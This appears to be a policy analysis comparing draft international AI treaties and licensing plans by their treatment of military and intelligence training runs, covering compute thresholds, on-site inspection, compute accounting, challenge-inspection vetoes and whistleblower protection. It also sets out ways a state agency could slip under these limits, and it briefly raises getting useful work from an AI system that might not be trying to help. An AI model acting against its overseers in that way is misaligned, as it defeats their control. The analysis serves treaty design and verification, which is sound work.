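A developer needs a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. It must submit a detailed plan for limiting the risks, including procedures to shut down a system that proves unacceptably dangerous. The plan has to match the commitments that sixteen AI developers signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. One of them, the Technology Innovation Institute, belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, but none was a defence ministry or an intelligence agency.

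*A Narrow Path* would require a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 101 H100s. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and, much as banks do, check who their customers are. These checks would make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to rent chips through a front company. Koopmanschap and Barten found customer checks in only two of the eight proposals they compared, including this one.

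The third licence covers applications built on a licensed model. In ControlAI's American brief, applicants must also declare the purpose and economic sector of each application. If the rule applied to air forces, an air force that adapted a commercial chatbot to choose targets would have to declare that purpose.

At full speed, a data centre at the compute licence threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to complete a run at the training licence threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A data centre too small to need a compute licence therefore could not quickly finish a run that needs a training licence. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path* prohibits runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and data centres above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The largest data centre it permits would also need a little over three years to complete the largest run it permits.

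Miotti explains the reasoning in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He compares the delay to nuclear "breakout time", the time a state would need to build a bomb once it decided to break its promises. A developer in a hurry would have to smuggle in more chips or link several data centres, and either would give inspectors more chances to notice.

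An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut down a model. One reader of the plan's executive summary worried that companies would hesitate to comply because of the cost. The reader suggested letting the regulator shut down models directly, with companies able to sue if it acted needlessly. Intelligence agencies would probably resist this even more than companies, since another body could then shut down a system during an operation.

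The licences would be national, but *A Narrow Path* also proposes an International AI Safety Commission modelled on the IAEA. According to Miotti, the commission would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each country had a licensing system and enforced the safety conditions. Countries would also monitor each other.

Licensing depends on a regulator being able to recognise a dangerous project from its application. On the podcast, Miotti himself says that nobody can predict what a model of a given size will be able to do, and compares the study of intelligence to the study of temperature before thermometers. He therefore wants several safeguards besides the licence. Under one of them, an AI that outperforms human remote workers would count as having crossed the compute threshold, however little computation went into it. This would catch a model that became dangerous through better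 algorithms, but only after somebody had trained it.

Scher and colleagues reject licensing for dangerous runs because regulators know no better than developers how to make a very capable AI safe. In practice, their agreement differs from ControlAI's plan on runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, which the agreement prohibits and the plan allows, with a licence required from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards. If nobody can tell which runs in that range are safe, the licence mostly confirms that the developer has adequate documentation and can turn the system off.

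### Who would license a government

ControlAI's briefs describe the regulated developers as companies. In the American brief, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies advise the board and use the regulator's analysis. The brief recommends against putting the regulator inside the department or an intelligence agency, because legal limits on how these bodies handle information about Americans would make it difficult for them to deal with US companies. ControlAI does not discuss the conflict of interest that would arise if the Defense Department licensed its own models.

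Oversight of classified AI projects might resemble American nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors, but not the Navy's reactors or most of the Energy Department's weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created a separate Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee those plants. The board can investigate and publish recommendations, but the Energy Department may reject them. A similar board for classified AI would give the government expert criticism from outside the project, but the department that wanted the model would still make the decision.

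The regulator would also need enough independence to refuse its own government. For the United States, ControlAI proposes a panel of commissioners like the one that runs the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. Their terms would be staggered, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. These rules make it hard for one party to take over the panel quickly, but they offer less protection against a determined president. In June 2025, Donald Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term had not ended.

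In Britain, ControlAI would put the independent regulator under the science ministry. To stop a training run by GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, the regulator would therefore have to challenge another part of the government that oversees it.

The United States has not adopted such a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models, which the Trump administration reportedly finalised in August 2026 but did not publish. In June the administration had used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos. The executive branch can evidently stop a company without a licensing law, so such a law would matter more for the executive's own projects, but only if Congress wrote it to cover them.

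The international commission could partly fill this gap by requiring every national licensing system to cover the state's own training. A government that exempted its intelligence agencies would then fail the commission's review. ControlAI would need to add this requirement explicitly, because otherwise a country could pass the review with a strict system that covers only companies.

### Regulators in China

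Another objection to ControlAI's plan is that China could not give regulators the independence the plan requires. In 2003 China created an electricity regulator on the Western model, but the state planning commission kept control of prices, and the government abolished the regulator ten years later. Local officials can also obstruct regulation. After Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their factories, and the central government eventually sent its own inspectors.

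An AI company that brought jobs and prestige to a province might get similar protection. A military project would be even harder to regulate, because the Communist Party directs both the army and the civilian ministries. If the Party told a regulator to overlook a training run by the People's Liberation Army, the regulator would have no court or parliament outside the Party's control to appeal to.

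China's civil nuclear industry offers a more realistic model. Its regulators sit inside government ministries, but they have technical expertise, and IAEA inspectors visit some of the plants. An AI treaty could require regulators to be competent and keep records that foreigners can check, instead of relying on their independence. That would help with American regulators too. But the nuclear example does not extend to the military, because IAEA inspectors in China visit only civilian facilities that the government has offered for inspection.

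### Approval by rival inspectors

Scher and colleagues propose that rival states check each other, so their draft needs no independent regulator. A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it in advance and disclose all the training code and data, including any classified data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and the coalition's staff monitor it.

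The inspectors also compare the training methods with a list of approved techniques. This supports the agreement's separate ban on research that would make AI more capable, because a new method in the code probably means that somebody has done banned research.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. With another improvement of that size, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would produce what had previously taken 3.6 × 10²⁴, well above the ban threshold. An army with a secret method could therefore comply with the compute limit and still build a model that the drafters wanted to prevent. The list makes such a method hard to use openly, but it also delays harmless improvements until the technical body approves them.

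Because both countries must sign, a Chinese inspector can refuse a run by the US National Security Agency, and an American inspector can refuse one by the Chinese army. An inspector might also refuse a harmless run just to slow down a rival. Fear of retaliation should limit this, since both countries will have runs to submit, but a country with few runs planned would have less to lose.

Countries other than the United States and China have a weaker position. A French intelligence agency would need American and Chinese approval for a training run of 10²³ FLOP in France, while France would have no say over similar runs in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues accept this inequality because they want the agreement to reflect the actual distribution of power and think a small governing body can change the rules faster.

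That body is the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, each with a veto. The council can add states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, where ASML makes its lithography machines, would have a good claim to a seat. So would South Korea, which has two of the three companies that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips.

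The vetoes give each superpower some security, because the other can neither raise the training limits alone nor outvote it. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to place dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, failed partly over vetoes. The United States insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union, which expected to be outvoted, refused.

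The two members' vetoes work well for approving runs, since a run cannot lawfully start without both signatures, but they make the council unlikely to act against either member. If inspectors found a secret American run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the United States could presumably block a council decision to punish it. China would then have to respond outside the council, with sanctions or the protective actions that Article XII allows.

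### The agency that the 2023 treaty postpones

Miotti's 2023 draft treaty would regulate training runs above 10²¹ FLOP before any international agency existed to oversee them. The parties would promise to negotiate such an agency later. Until then, each government would decide whether the safeguards for training runs, including those by its own armed forces, were adequate.

Negotiations of this kind can fail. Governments spent years negotiating a protocol to give the Biological Weapons Convention the inspectors it lacks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model. Its text established an inspection agency, and states spent the four years between signature and entry into force preparing the agency.

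In *Taking control*, Miotti would eventually like a national or international regulator to review any training run above the oversight threshold. MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium, would certify these regulators. A government could still license its own army's runs, but approving reckless projects would put its regulator's certification at risk.

### Laboratories above the limit

MAGIC would also have its own laboratory. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose that MAGIC be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and that it work under tight security and share the benefits among its member states. *Taking control* makes MAGIC the sole exception to the ban on training above the upper threshold. National armies therefore could not lawfully train such a model, although their states would jointly run a laboratory that could.

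This would give MAGIC conflicting roles, because it would certify the regulators of other projects while running the most dangerous project itself. Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *A Narrow Path* assigns monitoring to the International AI Safety Commission and research to a separate laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD).

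On the podcast, Miotti describes GUARD as an equivalent of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with the security of a secret national programme. It would be allowed to do more advanced research than private companies. Its goal would be "transformative AI", powerful enough to automate some kinds of work and solve hard scientific problems, but it would be forbidden to build superintelligence. Countries that signed the treaty would receive the results once GUARD had proved them safe.

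GUARD is partly an incentive, because a country that gives up its own large training runs would get a share in something better and so have less reason to race ahead alone. The podcast's host asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on these benefits, since many discoveries would also have harmful uses. Miotti acknowledged that a system that understood most of biology could help design new diseases, so GUARD might release some results only to member governments.

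That restriction would keep dangerous tools from terrorists, but it could give defence ministries access to them. A government that received a powerful biology model for its hospitals could pass it to a military laboratory. The plan would then be supplying armies with the most capable models, which it bars them from training. GUARD could reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own computers and answering requests from member governments, which would let it refuse dangerous requests.

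Tolga Bilge's treaty blueprint, one of the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, also limits its joint laboratory, with a cap of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is about six times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1, so the laboratory could study models somewhat larger than R1.

### Whether a joint laboratory is safer

If nobody knows how to control a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, an international laboratory cannot control it either. Its staff might be more careful than an army's, but they would use the same methods on the same kind of system. Scher and colleagues apply this argument to every plan to keep working towards superintelligence under better supervision, including a joint global project.

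Supporters of a joint laboratory can reply that much of the danger comes from haste. A company or an army that fears a rival may skip tests, whereas a laboratory with no lawful competitor could spend years on them. Belfield makes a related argument that his proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and companies could be safer and more legitimate than projects led by large technology companies or single states.

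However, China would probably see that partnership as the other side's national project with more countries involved. A treaty that exempts a joint laboratory should therefore name the laboratory or specify its members. If any multinational project qualified, three allied intelligence agencies could set up a joint data centre and claim the exemption.

Joint ownership does not guarantee security either. In the early 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the uranium enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. A member state's engineers could learn GUARD's methods in the same way and use them in a military laboratory.

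A second argument for the laboratory is that safety researchers may need powerful models to study, or even to do some of the research for them. Scher and colleagues briefly give two reasons to doubt that models could do the research. An early system might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and a more capable one would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also need some assurance that the system was trying to help, or that they could get useful work out of it if it was not. Scher and colleagues do not rule out success, but they consider the approach an irresponsible gamble.

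Whether a joint laboratory is worth having also depends on how well states would keep to a halt without one. If there is a 20% chance that some state secretly builds superintelligence during the halt, and a 50% chance that a secret project ends in catastrophe, the total risk is 10%. Suppose a joint laboratory would give states enough of a stake in the agreement to reduce the chance of a secret project to 5%. The risk from secret projects would then fall to 2.5%, and the laboratory would be worth having if its own risk of causing a catastrophe was below about 7.7%.

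The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two separate questions that people debating the laboratory tend to merge. Miotti's case for GUARD rests largely on whether a laboratory would keep states from defecting. Scher and colleagues worry most about whether anybody could show that the laboratory's own risk was low. Present methods cannot measure that risk for a much more capable system, so Scher and colleagues have the stronger position for now on any laboratory without a ceiling. A laboratory limited to models only slightly beyond existing ones is easier to defend.

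Scher and colleagues include a cautious, globally monitored joint development project among their possible conditions for ending the halt. They would first want a field of safety research with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

### Exceptions for particular uses

The MIRI agreement exempts no laboratory, but its technical body may authorise runs above the limits for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. A navy that wanted to train a sonar model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could apply under this provision before it started training.

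The exceptions depend on what the model is for, so an army could apply for one, just as a hospital or a car maker could. An army might ask to train a model that drives supply lorries and later install it in an armed vehicle, or it might apply openly to train a model for a weapon. The agreement exists to prevent superintelligence, and a system that can only recognise tanks is probably safe in that sense, even if it helps to kill people. If negotiators wanted "safe" to have a wider meaning, they would have to define it.

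A developer can also declare a narrow purpose more easily than the agency can verify it. A driving model trained on road video and steering commands is unlikely to become a general reasoner. But developers increasingly build driving systems on top of models trained on text and images of every kind, and those models are still general after they are trained to drive a lorry. Scher and colleagues want the exceptions to cover application-specific AI, so the Director-General should examine the training data as well as the stated purpose.

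The exceptions also require judging a project's purpose, which a compute threshold was meant to avoid. This seems acceptable because the developer must ask permission first and the technical body can refuse.

### An intelligence agency plans a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model that can read intercepted messages and find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. It plans to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 2.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The agency has 2,000 H100s in its own data centre. At DeepSeek's training speed per chip, the run would take eight and a half days and use chip time worth about $800,000.

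The table assumes that the agency's country has joined each draft and that the rules apply to government bodies.

| Draft | May the agency train the model? | What it must do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | Yes, with safeguards | Show that it follows appropriate regulations | Its own government, until the parties create an agency |
| MAGIC | Yes, after a review | Submit the run for review | A regulator certified by MAGIC |
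| *A Narrow Path* | Yes, without a training licence | Get a compute licence for the data centre | The national regulator |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Yes, without registering the run | Use chips that need regular permission to keep computing | Whoever operates the remote governor |
| Bilge's blueprint | No | Leave the run to the joint laboratory | Nobody can authorise the agency |
| MIRI agreement | Only with approval | Report the run, disclose code and data, and use approved methods | American and Chinese inspectors |

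Under the 2023 treaty, the training run uses 500 times the computing power of the oversight threshold and half that of the ban threshold. The agency's lawyers might send a memorandum about its safeguards to a minister who had already approved the project. No foreign government would have a right to review that approval before the training began.

Under ControlAI's plan, the run is one-twentieth of the size that requires a training licence, but the data centre is about twenty times the size that requires a compute licence. The agency could avoid the compute licence too by using only 100 of its chips, though the run would then take five and a half months. Under *Keep the Future Human*, the agency could avoid the compulsory remote governor by using 1,000 chips, just below the threshold, and finish in 17 days.

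ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities could be a bigger obstacle, because it applies to models of any size. One item covers AI systems that can access external networks, "even with authorisation", if the regulator considers the extent of the access unsafe. This rule seems to describe a model that breaks into foreign computers. A regulator with authority over the agency could therefore forbid the model even though the agency needed no licence to train it. But the regulator would first have to learn that the model existed, and a training run too small to need a licence would produce no application to alert it.

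The MIRI agreement is the only draft in the table that would involve foreign inspectors in the decision at this size. An American agency would have to disclose intercepted messages to a body that includes Chinese inspectors, and some of those inspectors' colleagues may have written the messages. The agency would therefore probably look for another way to get its model.

An intelligence agency could fairly easily train a model on secret data without showing that data to the inspectors. A company could first train a general model of the size the agency wanted on public text and obtain the inspectors' approval without revealing any secrets. The agency could then buy the model and train it further on its own intercepts with up to 10²² FLOP, which requires neither a report nor a signature. For a model with 30 billion parameters, that is enough for about 55 billion tokens, or 2% of the original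 training data. The inspectors would have examined 98% of the computation used to train the agency's model, but not the training on intercepts.

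## Inspecting classified training and sensitive facilities

An army that trained a model above the compute limit in a building closed to foreigners would violate both draft treaties, but other governments may never be able to prove it. The MIRI agreement has the most detailed access rules of any draft, but it also gives governments several ways to limit access at military and intelligence sites.

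Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but their hosts don't want them to see anything else. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied this problem, and an article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, applies their work to AI. Vaynman and Volpe look at how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of a country's activities. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also deeply integrated, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the treaty.

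Biology laboratories are hard to monitor, and inspecting them can expose unrelated sensitive work, which helps explain why governments failed to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. A large data centre is easier to monitor, but its chips may be used for commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so inspectors checking one training run may have to look at all of this work.

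### What inspectors may see of a training run

Under Article IV of the MIRI agreement, a government that wants approval for a training run above 10²² FLOP must let the technical body's staff see all the training data, including classified data. The government may supervise the staff, and a log records what they open. They may work at the site or through an approved secure channel, but they may not remove data or storage devices. If the government withholds too much, the technical body can refuse to approve the run.

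These rules protect the files better than they protect what inspectors learn from reading them. An inspector who reads intercepted messages will remember whose phones the intelligence agency has tapped. The log would help that agency work out which secrets the inspector had seen, but it could not make them secret again.

The technical body may also ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model), including the final one. Article X requires the body to give the United States and China all the compliance-related information it receives, without filtering. But under Article XIII, governments do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. If the Chinese army submitted a model, American officials could cite Article X to demand a copy, and Chinese officials could cite Article XIII to refuse. The negotiators would need to resolve this conflict, because a rival with a copy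 of a military model could use it and study its weaknesses.

In an earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency would have kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Scher and colleagues now favour sharing this information because they expect the United States and China to insist on verification based on their own analysis. Other countries would reveal their runs to both but have no right to learn about American or Chinese runs.

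### Lighter rules for sensitive sites

Article VII requires governments to accept continuous on-site verification at every declared chip cluster. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and controls built into the chips. Paragraph 5 allows the methods to vary by site, so sites that are sensitive for national security might have more automated checks and "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors".

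Scher and colleagues give two reasons for treating sites differently. Data centres formerly used to train leading models could contribute most to a banned run, so they may need closer monitoring than others. Lighter rules for some sites would also make the agreement easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept. They still want verification that these sites do no dangerous AI work, and they admit that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if others see it as unfair. An earlier version of the same commentary, *Article VII* on the book's website, warned that this was especially likely if the decision-making was "unbalanced". The later text omits that warning, although it gives the United States and China the only initial seats on the governing council.

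Paragraph 5 does not specify who decides that a site is sensitive, or what evidence the host must provide. A government could try to put its largest AI cluster on a military base to get lighter treatment. The technical body would have some grounds to resist, since under the same paragraph it must also consider how likely a site is to be used for AI. On that basis, a base full of new AI chips should get more scrutiny than an old code-breaking computer.

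Paragraph 3 is a stronger safeguard. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a cluster, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors or instruments must confirm that it stays off. A defence ministry that refused access would therefore lose the use of its cluster. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States and China could each keep an unverified military cluster running. Brazil could do so only if a council member used its veto on Brazil's behalf.

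The lighter rules also depend on monitoring technology that does not yet work well enough. Scher and colleagues write that current technology probably has security flaws that would let a chip's owner bypass it. Until better technology exists, they expect verification to require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off. Reducing inspectors' physical access to a military site during the first few years would therefore remove the most reliable check available.

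### Checking a computer without reading its data

Inspectors can learn something about a data centre without entering it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States kept thirty inspectors beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years to check the trucks that left (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). They could weigh large vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but they could not enter the factory. Inspectors at a similar post outside a military data centre could count the chips going in and measure electricity, heat and network traffic.

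Inspectors can estimate the maximum size of a training run from an electricity meter alone. Parshall estimates that an H100 and its cooling draw about 1.6 kilowatts. At the rate DeepSeek achieved, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 807,000 chip-hours, or about 1.3 gigawatt-hours. If a site with H100s used half a gigawatt-hour in a year, it almost certainly did not complete such a run that year. But a busy site with 2,000 H100s uses 1.3 gigawatt-hours every 17 days, so its inspectors also need to know what kind of work the chips are doing.

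Training and running a model may produce different patterns of power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might use these patterns to distinguish AI development from deployment. A MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), estimates that classifying work from such outside measurements would probably require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the hardware but not to the code. An intelligence agency might accept this, since power measurements would not reveal the content of its messages. It is much less certain that the method would work against a government trying to disguise its training.

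Inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. With 2025 methods, chips training a model had to exchange data much faster than chips running a finished one, so Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables. An intelligence agency could still run a chatbot on secret documents, and inspectors would check the cables without seeing the documents.

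Slow cables would cripple a supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, because simulations need fast connections too. Another option in Article VII is to restrict the number formats that chips can use. Limiting a simulation computer to 64-bit arithmetic would slow AI training considerably, but not enough for the largest machines. El Capitan can perform about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ 64-bit operations per second, and the agreement counts each as four, so El Capitan would reach the ban threshold in about a day at full speed.

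In another method, compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of everything the chips do, and inspectors check that it is accurate. The operator then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a banned run. Suppose an intelligence agency has 2,000 H100s, which provide 1.44 million chip-hours in 30 days. The table shows how much of that time the register must cover to rule out a hidden run within the month, again at DeepSeek's rate.

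| Hidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the month's chip time that the register must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on training) | 807,000 | More than 44% |
| 10²³ FLOP (ban on post-training) | 80,700 | More than 94% |
| 10²² FLOP (approval required) | 8,070 | More than 99.4% |

Compute accounting can therefore rule out a large secret run fairly easily, but ruling out a small one takes almost perfect records. The records also have to be true. To test them, inspectors could choose pieces of declared work at random and run them again. If 5.6% of the entries were false, enough to hide a run of 10²³ FLOP, checking about 50 pieces would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.56% were false, inspectors would need to check more than 500. (This assumes that the pieces are of equal size and that running one again always exposes a false entry.)

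To rerun an intelligence agency's work, inspectors need its code and data. The MIRI report proposes rerunning the work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, similarly suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together. The intelligence agency would still have to bring its secrets into a building that a rival helps guard.

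*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre and the outside world. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a much larger set of data. It does not reveal the data in practice, but changing the data changes the number. If inspectors hold the fingerprints of everything that passed through the link, they can tell whether the operator later shows them altered records. The two sides do not need a processor that both trust, which helps when each suspects the other's hardware of containing a back door. Someone would still have to make sure that no data entered or left by another route.

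The most ambitious methods build the check into the chip, which could in principle prove how much training it had done without revealing anything else. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, which estimated that the ideal version would take two to five years to develop. Less secure but possibly workable versions could be ready in months. A year later, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress, so they counted the two to five years from 2025. They estimated that adding the technology to existing chips would take another one to two years, making it widely available between about 2028 and 2032.

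That estimate assumes that governments might try to cheat but would face serious consequences if caught. The assumption is less realistic for the United States and China than for most countries, because either could veto any punishment by the council.

Other experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to develop chips that could settle disputes between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also warns that confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two sides run an agreed program without seeing each other's data, is probably not secure against every state. The board consulted Scher, Trager and Harack, among others, so its brief is not a fully independent check on their work.

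*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is more optimistic and argues that "whole-lab inspections" already make a verified slowdown technically possible. This may be right for companies, whose main secrets are commercial, but a signals-intelligence agency would find it much harder to open a whole laboratory to a rival. For classified sites, the methods that are ready now either show little more than how busy the chips are or expose much of what the site is for.

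These methods all work better for training than for finding out what a finished model is used for. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish harmless AI activities from dangerous ones. An army using an old model to plan supply deliveries could look the same from outside as one using it for banned AI research.

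### Surprise inspections and the veto

Article X lets a country request a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site in another country. The request must be based on credible information, and all members of the Executive Council must approve it. The host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from another country may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

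The text does not bar a council member from voting on its own case. If China suspected a secret cluster at an American air base, the United States could vote against an inspection. It could also protect a British or Israeli site. Britain and Israel have no vote, but any host can delay an inspection under Article X, because the host must approve the inspection team. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors to reduce disputes over the team.

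Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its most important rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A government can object to individual inspectors only before it receives notice of an inspection.

The convention is slower, since a host can keep inspectors out of the site for about five days. It also allows "managed access", under which the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, but must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way. This works for chemical inspections because inspectors can often take a sample from a pipe without reading the files in the next room. At an AI site, the computers hold the evidence, and logging them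 off would hide the training run itself. Managed access would therefore need to include something like the power records or fingerprints described above.

The convention took effect in 1997, and no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under its stronger rule. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied the verification rules in 33 treaties, argue that governments avoid formally accusing states backed by a great power. They propose that unusual patterns in chip sales or electricity use automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. This would also get around the veto. It would work less well for military bases that generate their own power, which are among the places where challenge inspections matter most.

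A simpler change would bar council members from voting on inspections of their own sites. China and the United States could then each order up to 20 inspections a year in the other country. Both governments might still refuse, because inspectors at a data centre might learn much more than inspectors learned by counting warheads under New START.

### When a government blocks an inspection

If the United States blocked an inspection, China would still have its own intelligence services. Article X assumes that both superpowers will run independent verification programmes. It forbids countries from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, or deliberately concealing things from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against such interference in their data, all in treaties between two countries, and argue that a treaty with many members would benefit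 from one too. Scher and colleagues point out that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has many members but has never entered into force, contains similar language.

Satellites cannot show whether the computers in a building are training a model or forecasting the weather. Under Article XI, China could demand an explanation within five days. If the explanation was unconvincing, an inspection could still clear up a false suspicion peacefully. If the United States vetoed the inspection, China would be left with sanctions or force.

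Removing the veto would not guarantee access either. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two North Korean sites after member states gave it intelligence about them, and North Korea refused. Other governments could at least infer from the refusal that something was wrong. China could infer less from an American veto, because the United States might veto any inspection of a secret site, whether or not the site held a banned project.

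### The military exemption in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's standard agreement with countries that have renounced nuclear weapons requires inspections of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Paragraph 14 of the model text lets a country withdraw material from inspection for military uses other than weapons or other explosives, mainly to power submarines. The country must tell the agency how much material is involved and promise not to make weapons with it. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Brazil and Australia have both opened talks with the agency about such arrangements for planned submarines.

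An equivalent rule for AI would let a navy withdraw chips from monitoring if it promised not to use them for banned training. This would be much riskier than the nuclear version, because inspectors can measure returned uranium to see whether any is missing, but a chip comes back unchanged whatever it has computed. In one year outside monitoring, 2,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at DeepSeek's rate, twenty times the ban threshold, and the navy could keep a copy of the resulting model.

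The MIRI agreement has no such exemption, which seems right for a treaty that bans training. ControlAI would have to make the same choice, because *A Narrow Path* models its international commission on the IAEA. The plan's executive summary gives no terms for inspecting military sites, and a commission that copied the IAEA's standard agreement unchanged would inherit paragraph 14.

### A promise to negotiate access

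Miotti's 2023 draft treaty covers military training but gives foreign inspectors no right of entry. Under Article V, governments recognise that others must be able to verify their chip reports and promise to negotiate in good faith a protocol that would let independent evaluators investigate within their borders.

Until the negotiations finish, a defence ministry could lawfully turn away every foreign visitor. A government that did not want inspections could prolong the talks for years without clearly breaking its promise, since negotiating in good faith does not oblige anyone to agree. The annual review conference could put some pressure on such a government.

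The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament, warns that rules for military AI could end up like the Biological Weapons Convention, which has voluntary reports and no verification. It notes that the powers that blocked the convention's inspection protocol in 2001 are now resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. Miotti's treaty is more exposed to this danger than the MIRI agreement because governments would give up nothing by signing it before they had agreed on inspections.

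Postponing the details would let governments start reporting their chips at once, while engineers developed better ways to check military sites without exposing secrets. Setting a deadline for the details would keep most of that advantage. For example, the treaty could require governments to switch off their large clusters if they had not agreed on a protocol within two years.

### Informants

People who work on a secret project may be the best source of information about it. Much of what the outside world knew about Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be similarly useful, since rival governments may be unable to gather intelligence inside military facilities. They add that some staff might be frightened of superintelligence.

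Article X of the MIRI agreement protects employees, contractors and public officials who report violations in good faith, along with their families. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them for reporting, and must offer asylum to informants from other countries. Confidentiality contracts do not apply to protected reports. Informants can report to the technical body or to any government in the agreement, so an American engineer could lawfully tell China about a secret Pentagon cluster.

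Protecting informants would require large changes to national secrecy laws, which make such disclosures serious crimes. Legislators would also have to decide what happens to an informant who reveals other secrets while reporting a violation. For example, an engineer might need to hand over a site plan to prove that a cluster exists, and the plan might also show where the base stores its missiles. The article protects "credible information" about violations but does not limit what else an informant may disclose. Scher and colleagues considered paying informants, but noted that governments might see it as paying people to betray their countries.

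Miotti's treaty provides whistleblowers only "appropriate protections". It defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the state where the activity takes place or to a trusted international agency. Reporting to the state is little use if the state ordered the project, and the treaty's own agency would not exist at first. An army engineer who reported to a foreign government instead would not count as a whistleblower.

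Legal protection for informants matters less if a government is willing to ignore it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, described the country's weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Treating an informant this way would violate the MIRI agreement, but an engineer at a secret military laboratory would still have to get out of the country before the promise of asylum could help much.

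## What limits on training compute miss, and how the drafts revise them

Inspectors with full access to every data centre could still miss a dangerous model if its developers had learned to train it with less computation than the treaty's threshold. Better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and developers can also improve a model after its main training or while it runs. A fixed threshold therefore permits more capable models every year unless the parties keep lowering it or stop the research behind these improvements.

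### How fast a fixed threshold loses force

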